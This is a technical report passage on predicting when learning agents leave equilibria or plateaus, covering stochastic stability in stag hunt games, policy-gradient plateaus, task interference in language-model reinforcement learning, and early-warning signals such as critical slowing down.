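Treating all mistakes as equally likely is a strong assumption. Under logit choice, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff lost divided by a temperature T. The first player to abandon hare loses 3, while the eighth loses 0.2, because seven others are already hunting stag. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) adds up these losses along the path. For ten players, the total is 12.8 for leaving hare and 1.8 for leaving stag. The wait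 is of the order of e raised to the total loss divided by T. At T = 0.2, this is about 8,000 revisions to leave stag and 6 × 10²⁷ to leave hare, and halving T squares both numbers.

Two learning rules with the same long-run behaviour can stay at an equilibrium for different lengths of time. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) compares log-linear learning, where one player at a time makes a logit choice among all its actions, with Metropolis learning, where the player draws one alternative at random and compares it only with its current action. The two rules have identical long-run probabilities. Suppose a player's current action has a payoff of 1 and the others have payoffs of 2 and 5. Moving to the action with payoff 2 meets no barrier under Metropolis learning, because it is an improvement, but counts as a loss of 3 under log-linear learning, which compares every action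 with the best one. Jaleel and Shamma proved that when both rules keep a learner circulating in the same group of states, the barrier to leaving is never higher under Metropolis learning, so a learner can escape sooner under that rule even though it uses less information.

### Bounds on the wait, and shortcuts

Counting every path becomes impractical in larger games. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, gave a simpler test that also bounds the waiting time. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the group out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to bring the group into the basin from every starting point outside it.

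If an equilibrium's radius is larger than its coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order ε to the power of minus the coradius. In the ten-player stag hunt, hare has a radius of 8 and a coradius of 3, so the expected wait to reach hare from any starting point is at most of order ε⁻³.

The test can be inconclusive. In the example with three equilibria, C has a radius of only 2 and fails the test, even though the trees show that C is stochastically stable. B and C together pass, with a radius of 7 and a coradius of 5.

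Ellison also found that change is much faster when it can pass through intermediate resting places. If a new equilibrium is three mistakes away and ε is 0.01, the wait is about a million steps when all three mistakes must happen together. With two resting places on the way, each one mistake from its neighbours in either direction, the group wanders back and forth between them and arrives after about 600 steps on average. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate resting place from the number of mistakes along the path. Here that gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the wait is of order 1/ε.

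A forecaster needs to know whether each part of a new strategy is useful without the others. In hide-and-seek, the parts of box surfing don't seem to be. A seeker gains nothing from dragging a box to a locked ramp unless it also climbs onto the box and rides it, which may be partly why the plateau before box surfing lasted so long.

### Batch size in place of population size

These numbers are for a population of thirty, but similar reasoning applies to two agents in self-play. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2018), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, found that the number of games between updates has much the same effect as the number of players. A larger batch averages out more of the randomness, just as a larger population does.

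The learners keep a score for each action and choose by a logit rule. After every N games, a learner adds to each score the average payoff that the action would have earned in those games. Old scores shrink by a fraction α at each update. The main test was a hawk-dove game whose mixed equilibrium has both players choosing hawk half the time.

Without fading, this equilibrium is a saddle point. If one player happens to play hawk a little more often, the other does better by playing it less, and the gap grows until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. With enough fading, the gap shrinks again and the equilibrium is stable. Near the equilibrium, the gap grows or shrinks at a rate λ per update while random noise pushes it around. The average number of updates before it first reaches a size R is approximately

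T ≈ (ln w + 0.577 + ln 4)/(2λ) if the equilibrium is unstable,

T ≈ √(π/w) · eʷ/(2|λ|) if it is stable,

where w = N|λ|R²/σ² and σ²/N is the strength of the noise. Since w is proportional to the batch size N, the wait grows with the logarithm of N in the first case and exponentially in the second. The next table works this out for R = 0.05 and a rate of 0.0025 in both directions, which corresponds to a logit strength of 0.01 with α set to 0 or 0.005.

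| Games per update | Updates to leave the unstable equilibrium | Updates to leave the stable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 940 | 800 million |

To convert updates into games, multiply by the batch size.

Simulated learners left the unstable equilibrium at the times its formula predicts. The exponential formula for stable equilibria has weaker support. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues confirmed it in simulations of an evolving population, but their rock-paper-scissors runs with learners showed only that waits at a stable equilibrium grow faster than linearly with batch size. In this hawk-dove game, the learners can settle only in the stable equilibrium, so a pair that leaves it will drift back and won't have changed strategy for good.

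As at the tipping point of the stag hunt, it is easier to predict when the players will leave the unstable equilibrium than which direction they will take, because sampling errors alone determine which player becomes the hawk.

In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that agents trained with smaller batches failed to reach ramp defence in the episodes allowed. This does not fit the idea that noise in the updates drives agents out of a stable equilibrium, because smaller batches make updates noisier and so should have brought the next strategy sooner. One plausible explanation is that the agents had no barrier to cross and were instead looking for a rare success. A small batch is less likely to contain one, and noise is more likely to obscure it when it does.

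### Which equilibrium the learning rule favours

The stag hunt involves a single choice, whereas a trained agent faces a long series of situations. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) shows how to extend the theory to this case. In its system, a critic estimates the total reward that each combination of actions will bring in a given situation. An actor then applies one of the classical learning rules to a small game whose payoffs are these estimates. Under standard assumptions, the whole system's stochastically stable policies are the ones that the classical rule would select.

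Log-linear learning favours the policies that maximise a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player changes its action. These policies aren't necessarily best for the players. In the two-player stag hunt, the potential is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ, so log-linear learning favours hare, even though both players would earn more if they both hunted stag. At a temperature of 0.2, the pair spends about 22,000 times as long at hare as at stag.

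Another rule, in which each agent is either content or discontent, can favour the outcome with the highest total payoff. A content agent repeats its action and very rarely tries another. A discontent agent acts at random, and becomes content with a probability that rises steeply with the payoff it receives. The rule is guaranteed to favour that outcome only if players can always affect each other's payoffs. The stag hunt in this report doesn't meet this condition, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does.

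The framework identifies which policies persist when mistakes become very rare. Its long-run probabilities don't measure how long a learner keeps one policy before switching to another. It also treats each situation separately, while a neural network uses the same weights for all of them.

The way agents value risk also matters, as Mohammadi and colleagues showed. Their agents replace the average payoff with

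(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the uncertain payoff and E takes the average. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative β to bad ones. Against a partner who flips a coin, hunting stag pays 2 on average. With β = 1 an agent values it at 3.3, which beats the certain 3 from hare, and with β = −1 at only 0.7. In the stag hunt, this moves the tipping point to (e³ᵝ − 1)/(e⁴ᵝ − 1), with the following results for ten players.

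| β | Tipping point | Mistakes to leave hare | Mistakes to leave stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 4 | 7 |

In large populations, the stochastically stable equilibrium switches from hare to stag at β ≈ 0.61. β also has a large effect on waiting times. With ε = 0.01, ten players with β = 1 leave hare after about 500,000 periods on average, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for players who go by the plain average. However, Mohammadi and colleagues proved that if one equilibrium both has the higher payoff and is safer in the worst case, it is stochastically stable whatever the agents' attitude to risk, provided the population is large enough.

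All of these results assume fixed payoffs. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (Collins, Hines and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption for games with two actions. In its example, people decide whether to wear masks in an epidemic. As more people wear them, the virus spreads less and the reason to wear one weakens. The paper compares this changing game with a fixed one in which everybody wearing a mask maximises the potential. If masks are always at least as attractive in the changing game as in the fixed one, universal mask-wearing is stochastically stable there too. A similar comparison might work for self-play, where past play also alters present payoffs, but someone would first have to find a suitable fixed game.

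### Why the age of a plateau says so little

Go back to ten players who all hunt stag, with ε = 0.01. The chance of leaving in the next period is about 1 in 8,800. If two of them slip, the best reply is still stag, and in the next period the group is exactly where it was before. Nothing accumulates, so this chance, the hazard rate, stays the same in every period. If L is the length of the plateau, then

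P(L > s + t | L > s) = P(L > t).

A process with this property is called memoryless. The expected remaining wait is 8,800 periods whether 10 or 50,000 periods have already passed, so a long wait does not mean the shift is any closer.

For most other learners that leave a stable equilibrium through rare mistakes, the hazard rate is approximately constant. It may be different just after the group arrives, but it levels off once the group has had time to recover from a few disturbances, which takes far less time than it takes to escape. Such a plateau also gives very little warning of an escape until one is under way.

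The memoryless property relies on the forecaster knowing the hazard rate. A forecaster who doesn't know it should expect a plateau to continue for longer the longer it has already lasted, because a long plateau is evidence of a low hazard rate. Suppose the average wait is either 10 million or 1 billion episodes, and both seem equally likely at the start. The expected wait is then 505 million episodes. After 50 million episodes without a shift, the 1 billion figure is about 140 times as likely as the 10 million figure, and the expected remaining wait has risen to 993 million episodes.

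The hazard rate can also change for reasons that a forecaster can see. Developers often reduce exploration or the learning rate on a schedule, and each reduction makes an escape less likely. An agent may also explore less as it grows more certain of its current strategy. If ε falls as 1/t, where t is the number of periods, the hazard rate for leaving stag falls roughly as 120/t³. Summed over all periods from the hundredth onwards, this gives a group still at stag only about a 0.6% chance of ever leaving, even though it could leave in any period.

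Resting places along the way have the opposite effect. When a group has reached the second of two resting places, one more mistake is enough to complete the move, so its hazard rate is far higher than at the start. In that case, a forecaster should look at how far the group has got rather than how long it has been waiting, which is still of little use.

### Are the waits too long to matter?

The obvious objection to stochastic stability is that the population may take too long to reach the predicted equilibrium. If thirty players have settled on hare and ε is 0.01, they would need more than ten trillion times the age of the universe to leave, even at a billion periods per second. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) note that waits grow exponentially with population size when the chance of a mistake stays constant, and that a long-run outcome is relevant only if the population gets there in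 a reasonable time. Jaleel and Shamma raise the same objection for engineered systems, which have a limited lifetime. On this view, we mostly see the equilibrium whose basin the training run started in.

Ellison replied in 1993 that people usually respond to their neighbours and not to the whole population. Suppose the stag hunters stand in a ring, and one randomly chosen player at a time responds to the two players beside it. A single player who hunts hare by mistake makes hare the best reply for both neighbours, since hunting stag with one willing partner out of two has an average payoff of only 2. If one of the neighbours revises before the mistaken player does, the two hare hunters give each other a reason to keep hunting hare, and hare spreads around the ring. With ε = 0.01, the wait for a mistake that spreads is about 150 revisions, however many players there are. When everyone responds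 to the whole population instead, the wait is about 30,000 revisions for ten players and 8 billion for thirty.

Local interaction speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone hunts hare, but does little to speed up the move away from it. A player on the ring switches from hare to stag only if both neighbours hunt stag, so leaving hare takes mistakes by at least half the players.

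A second reply is that real mistakes are not vanishingly rare. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, therefore look for the outcome with the highest long-run probability at a given level of noise, instead of in the limit of zero noise. With enough noise, the wait is short even in a large population. If each stag hunter errs with probability 0.3, on average 30% of them hunt hare in the next period. That is past the tipping point of 25%, so the group can switch without an unusually large number of mistakes. A group of ten leaves stag after 1.6 periods on average, and a group of thirty leaves after 1.4. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof call this fast convergence, meaning that the expected wait stays below a fixed bound no matter how large the population is.

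At ε = 0.3, players leave stag so quickly that there is hardly a plateau to forecast, though ten players still take about 630 periods to leave hare. The useful cases for forecasting have enough noise for a shift to happen during training, but not so much that it happens at once. In the stag hunt, that range is narrow. As ε falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the time ten players take to leave hare rises from about 630 periods to 2.7 million.

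How long a group stays at an equilibrium also depends on why its members make mistakes. If agents experiment more when they earn less, hare hunters, who earn 3, will make more mistakes than stag hunters, who earn 4. Suppose hare hunters err with probability 0.32 and stag hunters with probability 0.01. Ten players then leave hare after roughly 400 periods and stag after 8,800, so the group spends most of its time hunting stag. Estimating a waiting time, or even telling which equilibrium will last longer, therefore requires measuring how often agents depart from their usual behaviour at each equilibrium. Developers can do this during a plateau by logging how often the agent tries each action, though only for actions they have thought to count.

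## Why does reinforcement learning stall without an opponent?

In the stag hunt, learners stay at an equilibrium because moving away from it would reduce their reward. But a single agent can also stall in an environment that never changes, even where a small step towards a better policy would immediately increase its reward. This usually happens because the agent produces its own training data. If it rarely succeeds, it has few successes to learn from, so it improves slowly.

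### A wait of one over the success rate

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Let J be the probability of choosing the right one, which is also the expected return. The policy has a single weight θ, with J = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ), so a small rise in θ raises J at the rate J(1 − J). Policy gradient moves θ at the rate J(1 − J) too, because successes come with frequency J and each one pushes θ up by 1 − J. Multiplying the two rates gives

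dJ/dt = J²(1 − J)².

In supervised learning, the training program supplies the right action every time, whatever the agent would have done. Each example then pushes θ up by 1 − J, not just the successes, and one factor of J disappears:

dJ/dt = J(1 − J)².

| Starting success rate | Reinforcement learning: time to reach 10% | then from 10% to 90% | Supervised learning: time to reach 10% | then from 10% to 90% |
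|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 27 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 27 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 27 | 7.1 | 13 |

(The reinforcement learning times are double those for policy gradient in the stag hunt section, where the learner had a separate score for each action.)

While J is small, the first equation is close to dJ/dt = J², with solution 1/J(t) = 1/J₀ − t, where J₀ is the starting success rate, so the plateau lasts about 1/J₀. Starting with a success rate ten times lower makes the plateau ten times longer, but adds only 2.3 time units for a supervised learner.

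The solution can also be used to forecast when the plateau will end, because 1/J falls in a straight line. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12% over 10,000 training steps. Then 1/J has fallen from 1,000 to 833, and at that pace it will reach zero in another 50,000 steps. The change is hard to see on an ordinary plot of J, because halfway through those 50,000 steps the success rate has only doubled, to 0.24%.

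Training the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, as if they were supervised examples, can shorten the wait in updates but not in attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the gradient for this, at the current policy, is the policy gradient divided by the success rate, J. This cancels one factor of J, so if every update uses the same number of successes, the number of updates falls to the supervised figure. But each success takes 1/J attempts to collect, so the total number of attempts stays the same.

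### Two tasks that share a weight

Real agents learn many things at once with the same network, and this can make the wait much longer. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the smallest example, which has two situations and two actions. Picture an agent that sees a red or a blue light and must press the left button for red and the right button for blue. It has one weight for each light, θ₁ and θ₂, and a shared weight θ₃ for a general preference for the left button. Its success rates on the two tasks are

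J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Writing g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), the gradients are

∇J₁ = g₁(1, 0, 1) and ∇J₂ = g₂(0, 1, −1).

The last entries have opposite signs because a stronger preference for the left button helps with red and hurts with blue. Schaul and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In this example the similarity is always −1/2.

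Training follows the sum of the gradients, so

dJ₁/dt = g₁(2g₁ − g₂),

dJ₂/dt = g₂(2g₂ − g₁).

When both success rates are low, g₁ and g₂ are close to J₁ and J₂. The agent then gets worse at red whenever it is more than twice as good at blue. If the two success rates start near zero, with every direction away from zero equally likely, one task has such a lead about 59% of the time. The agent gets better at that task and worse at the other until it has almost fully learned the first. It is then close to a saddle point, where one success rate is 1 and the other is 0. It still has to learn the second task, starting from a lower success rate than it had when training began.

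Solving the equations from a start of 5% on red and 15% on blue gives the following course.

| Time | Success on red | Success on blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 54 | 0.65% (lowest point) | 98.7% |
| 180 | 10% | 98.8% |
| 195 | 90% | about 95% |

Average success stays between 45% and 55% from time 12 to time 180. The agent then learns red in 15 time units, which is an abrupt shift by the definition used here. Without the shared weight, the agent would have reached 90% on red by time 38. With the shared weight but an equal start of 10% on each task, it would have reached 90% on both by time 27.

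Schaul and colleagues define such a plateau formally. With J now standing for the total over all tasks, training has an ε-plateau at a point where

0 ≤ dJ/dt ≤ ε, d²J/dt² = 0 and d³J/dt³ > 0.

At an ε-plateau, the learning curve stops flattening and starts to steepen, and its slope is at most ε. In the two-light example, these points lie where J₁ + J₂ = 1, close to either saddle point, and the slope is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². The run in the table crosses one when its success on red is about 0.8%, with a slope of about 0.0001. According to Schaul and colleagues, an ε-plateau delays learning by at most on the order of 1/ε steps. In this example, the delay grows more slowly, as 1/√ε, and is about 190 time units at a slope of 0.0001 and 600 at 0.00001.

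They also simulated many runs that started with an average success rate of 10%. Of those that learned from their own actions, 20% crossed a plateau with a slope of 0.00001 or less. The effect vanished when each task had its own weights, and also when the tasks shared weights but the training data came from random actions or supervised examples. Very flat plateaus in this example therefore require both tasks that compete for weights and an agent that learns only from its own successes. Wider and deeper networks made no qualitative difference.

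The argument extends to other tasks whose gradient is f(J) times a direction. If f(0) = 0, an agent with no successes learns nothing, and there is a saddle point with plateaus near it. This happens with policy gradient, where f(J) = J(1 − J), but not with supervised learning, where f(J) = 1 − J and so f(0) = 1. Replacing even a tenth of the agent's actions with random ones makes f(0) positive.

With eight tasks and eight actions, runs typically learned about three tasks before the first plateau. After that, most learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the previous one. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the success rates of the last tasks have been suppressed for longest, so those tasks restart from the lowest rates. Second, an update that helps a new task can damage the ones already learned. Further training on the old tasks then reverses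 the update, so only changes that don't affect them last. Unlike the cycles in rock-paper-scissors, these runs have no formula for the ratio between one plateau and the next, so a forecaster can say only that the next plateau will probably be longer. A network that learns simple solutions before complex ones can also show this staircase pattern without any conflict between tasks.

It is less clear how common this is in practice. Schaul and colleagues suspect that it explains some plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent must learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them. But they point out that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, even in complex environments.

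### When the best action looks like the worst

An action can also become rare because it is temporarily a bad choice. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a game where this happens in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. The agent moves along a chain of states. In most of them it can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or carry on towards a reward of about 1. Carrying on is the better choice only if the agent already acts well in the states that follow. At first it doesn't, so policy gradient lowers the probability of carrying on. By the time the agent has learned the later states, it hardly ever tries the action that would take it there.

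The main states have three actions: carrying on and two ways of taking the smaller reward. Suppose the agent needed T steps to learn the state two places ahead. The proof then runs roughly as follows, leaving out constants:

1. Over those T steps, the score for carrying on falls to about −½ ln T.
2. Later, the score of one of the other two actions falls to about the same level.
3. Under policy gradient the three scores always add up to zero, so the remaining action has a score of about ln T.
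4. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the probability of carrying on is about T^(−1/2)/T, or T^(−3/2).
5. The time to recover is proportional to one over that probability, so this state takes about T^1.5 steps.

If the first wait is 10,000 steps, the waits two, four and six places further back are about a million, a billion and 30 trillion. Li and colleagues proved that the agent can need at least

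(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps before its average shortfall from the best possible value drops to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η the learning rate, γ the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions and computes its gradients exactly, so neither a bad start nor unlucky sampling is to blame.

This worst-case result comes from a game designed to be hard, and it doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way. It also depends on the learning rule. The natural gradient method mentioned earlier has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of states. Li and colleagues see this as a reason that related methods such as PPO, a widely used training algorithm, succeed in practice.

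A milder form of the same trap could affect language models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that an answer with a mediocre reward can draw probability away from a better but rarer one and stall policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time. Partial credit can therefore slow learning if the starting model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. The proof covers a single prompt and a simple policy with exact gradients, though Shang and colleagues also found partial credit harmful in experiments. An early rise in reward may thus be the start of a plateau, if the agent is settling on a mediocre answer.

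### Waiting for a first success

In the equations so far, learning is smooth, and even a tiny chance of success contributes to every update. A real agent learns from a limited number of attempts, and often none of them succeeds. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a common method for training language models, in which the model makes a group of attempts at a problem and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Unless training on other problems changes the policy, the chance of success stays the same, and the wait for a first success is memoryless, like the wait to escape a stable equilibrium.

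The length of the remaining wait depends on how far one success moves the policy. Suppose each success multiplies the odds of another by m, and failures change nothing. The average number of attempts before the success rate takes off is then

1/(J₀(1 − 1/m)),

and its standard deviation, as a fraction of that average, is √((m − 1)/(m + 1)). The table shows the results for a starting success rate of 1 in 10,000.

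| Effect of one success on the odds | Average number of attempts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1 million | 7% of the average |
| Twice as high | 20,000 | 58% |
| Ten times as high | 11,000 | 90% |

In the first row, the agent needs hundreds of successes, so luck averages out and the smooth equations give a good forecast. In the last row, most of the wait is for the first success, so two runs with identical settings can start improving at very different times. Making learning faster therefore makes its timing harder to predict.

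Qu and colleagues saw something close to the last row when they trained a four-billion-parameter model on a single hard problem. The model's reward was often zero until one attempt happened to succeed, and then it learned the solution quickly.

### Do tasks interfere in large networks?

Qu and colleagues then added an easy problem to the hard one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard problem, while a closely related one of the same difficulty did much less harm. They judged relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problems' texts. The same thing happened with 256 problems, each of which the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts.

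| Training problems | Success on the hard problems, one attempt each |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% |

Interference may not explain all of this drop, because the hard problems make up only a fifth of the last mixture and so receive less training. Qu and colleagues also added versions of the hard problems that included the opening of a human-written solution. With the same 1,000 easy problems, success on the hard problems without the opening rose to 14.0%. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the lack of early successes.

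Easier tasks can also help. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that can already carry out single steps and must learn to chain them, with a reward only for the right final answer. Its success rate on a task of L steps is roughly Δᴸ, where Δ is close to the chance of getting one step right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 5 steps in 59% of attempts but 35 steps in only 2.5%.

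Short and long tasks need the same skill, so practice on short ones gradually raises Δ for the long ones. If the lengths are close together, the agent starts to learn the next length before it has finished with the current one. If the gaps are large, the agent has almost perfected the short tasks and has little left to learn from them before the long ones provide any useful signal. Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps produce a long plateau followed by a much faster rise from 1% to 99% success, and that supervised training on every intermediate step avoids the initial flat region.

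They tested the idea by training models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters to multiply. When trained only on five-digit numbers, the smaller model got nothing right in 1,000 updates, although it passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates on three- or four-digit numbers. The models learned one length after another when the lengths in the training data were closely spaced, but when the gaps were large, accuracy at the longest length stayed at zero to the end of training. These runs support the predicted plateau, but they don't show that the plateau at the longest length ends.

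The two studies' results are more compatible than they seem. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, an update that helps with short problems also helps with long ones. Unrelated mathematics problems may have little in common except that they depend on the same weights, so an update that helps with one may hurt performance on another.

### What to measure during the plateau

Comparing the gradients of two tasks directly tests whether they help or hinder each other. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual prompts. If κ is the inner product of the gradients of two prompts' success rates, a small gradient step of size η that improves the first changes the second's success rate by about ηκ. When κ is negative, improving on one prompt lowers the success rate on the other.

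Gradient conflict can help predict whether there will be a plateau, but it may not help predict when the plateau will end. In the two-light example, the cosine similarity is −1/2 before, during and after the plateau. It can also stay steady in large networks. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between gradients for different wordings of a prompt, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and found that it averaged about 0.54 and was stable throughout training. Different wordings are a much weaker test than different tasks, however, and Qu and colleagues still list predicting interference before training as an open question.

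To predict the timing, a forecaster needs the success rate on each task separately. In the two-light example, average success looks flat for 168 time units, but success on red reaches its minimum at time 54 and then starts to rise. The remaining wait from that minimum is about 5/(6J₁). With J₁ at 0.65%, this gives 128 time units, and the agent reaches 10% after 126. A forecaster who tracks the suppressed task can therefore predict the end of a long plateau caused by interference well in advance.

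Measuring a low success rate precisely takes many attempts. Telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.12% takes roughly 200,000 attempts at each measurement. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 12,000, but by the time the rate has doubled, half the wait is over. When no attempts succeed, the results give almost no information about how long the wait will be. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 28% chance of producing 128 failures in a row, and one with a rate of 1 in a million will almost certainly do so, but the expected wait for the second is 10,000 times as long.

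One way to give rarely solved problems more influence is to reward the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. According to Barakat and colleagues, this multiplies a problem's gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is its success rate. For a rarely solved problem, this factor is close to k, so it can shorten a wait of 1/p by a factor of at most about k, and it has no effect until the model first solves the problem. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, larger values of k worsened results on hard problems.

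In the chain game, the program should instead measure the probability of carrying on in each state. The remaining wait is on the order of one over that probability, which the program can read from the policy without waiting for a success. But someone must already know which action to watch. Counting successes avoids this problem if each task has its own reward, because the count then includes any solution. In hide-and-seek, seekers earn the same reward for spotting a hider whether they surfed on a box or walked through an open door, so the count would not distinguish the first few successes of a new strategy from ordinary ones.

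## Which shifts can give a warning in principle?

Whether a shift can give a warning depends on its cause. When an agent's success rate J is climbing slowly from near zero, a forecaster can predict the end of the plateau because 1/J falls in a straight line. A forecaster can say very little about when agents in a stag hunt will leave an equilibrium through a rare run of mistakes, because their hazard rate is constant.

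Climate scientists have the same problem predicting abrupt changes in ice sheets and ocean currents. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of sudden change. A stable state can disappear as conditions drift, noise can push a system out of a state that stays stable, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. Learning agents also shift after passing slowly by a saddle point, in which case they were never in a stable state. The table shows the best a forecaster can hope for in each case.

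| Cause of the shift | What to measure | Will it come? | When? | What comes next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow passage by a saddle | growth of a small quantity | yes, once the growth is visible | good estimate | whatever is growing |
| A stable state disappears | recovery from small disturbances | yes, if the drift continues | rough estimate | only the direction of the first move |
| Random jump | strength of the noise | eventually | only a chance per step | usually unknown |
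| Drift too fast to follow | lag behind the moving state | yes, if the critical speed is known | depends on knowing the future drift | usually unknown |

### Growth beside a saddle point

Near a saddle point, an agent's distance from that point grows by the same factor in every step, so a few early measurements can predict when the shift will happen. Suppose a new strategy appears in 0.1% of an agent's games and, 10,000 steps later, in 0.2%. If the share keeps doubling at this pace, it will reach 50% in about 80,000 more steps.

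But the forecast depends heavily on the growth rule. If the strategy follows the 1/J rule, then 1/J has fallen from 1,000 to 500 and will reach zero in only another 10,000 steps. A third reading can show which rule applies, because the share will reach 0.4% after another 10,000 steps if it is doubling steadily, but after 5,000 under the 1/J rule.

The forecaster must also measure the quantity that grows, such as success on red in the two-light example. A large network has millions of weights, and nobody knows beforehand which combination to watch.

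### A stable state that disappears

When a stable state is about to disappear, there is a general signal that doesn't require knowing the new strategy. Let x be a small deviation from the stable state, such as the gap between how often an agent locks a box this week and its usual rate. Training pulls x back towards zero at a rate k, and noise of strength σ keeps disturbing it:

dx = −kx dt + σ dW,

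where dW is a random push with mean zero and variance dt. Two measurable quantities follow from this.

1. Without noise, x shrinks by a factor e⁻ᵏ in one time unit. New noise is independent of the old deviation, so the correlation between x now and x one time unit later, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is e⁻ᵏ.
2. The pull reduces the variance V at a rate of 2kV, and the noise adds σ² per time unit. The two balance when V = σ²/(2k).

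A stable state typically disappears by merging with a nearby tipping point. As the two get closer, the pull back to the stable state weakens, so the system recovers more slowly from disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. The strength of the pull, k, falls to zero when they meet. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold.

In the stag hunt with exploring Q-learners, for example, the state in which nearly everyone hunts stag exists only up to a temperature τ of about 0.2786. Its recovery rate is k = 1 − 4x(1 − x)/τ, where x is now the share of stag hunters. The variances below assume constant noise strength.

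| Temperature | Share hunting stag | k | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.2% | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.24 | 97.8% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| 0.26 | 96.4% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 0.27 | 95.3% | 0.33 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| 0.275 | 94.3% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| 0.278 | 93.3% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 8.8 |

Before the switch to hare, the share of stag hunters falls by only six percentage points while recovery becomes about nine times slower.

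The table also shows how to estimate when the shift will happen. Near this kind of disappearance, k² falls roughly in a straight line as conditions drift. A line through k² at temperatures of 0.24 and 0.26 reaches zero at 0.283, close to the true value. A line through k itself reaches zero at about 0.31, which would put the shift much too late.

In practice, the estimate is less precise. With 100 readings at each temperature, the difference in autocorrelation between 0.20 and 0.24 is smaller than its standard error, and only the later changes are clear. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found high error rates for common indicators even under favourable assumptions, though an indicator based on a model of the particular system did better. A longer series of readings helps only if conditions hardly change while the forecaster collects it.

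Noise can also push a system out of a stable state before that state disappears. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, simulated a system whose stable state was due to disappear after 900 time units. The system jumped out of it earlier, once the barrier to leaving had become small compared with the noise.

Slower recovery shows that a state is losing stability, but not that a large change will follow. Suppose agents in a population choose between left and right, and each earns 1 for matching its partner. When the exploration temperature τ is high, half choose each side, and this even split has a recovery rate of k = 1 − 1/(2τ). If a developer gradually reduces exploration by lowering τ, k reaches zero at τ = 0.5. The population then moves away from the even split gradually, with 62% on one side at τ = 0.49 and 76% at τ = 0.45. The warning signal is the same as before an abrupt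 shift, and it can't be used to predict which side most agents will choose.

### Random jumps

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also simulated a jump without drift. They kept conditions constant, made the noise 2.5 times as strong, and waited until the system jumped to its other stable state. Neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a warning, because k had not changed.

A forecaster can still notice if the noise itself grows. The standard escape-time formula gives an average wait for a jump of about 13,000 time units in this simulation, compared with about 10²² under the weaker noise of the other simulation. The stronger noise makes the variance about six times as large but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Rising variance at constant autocorrelation is therefore a sign that a jump has become more likely, though its timing remains random.

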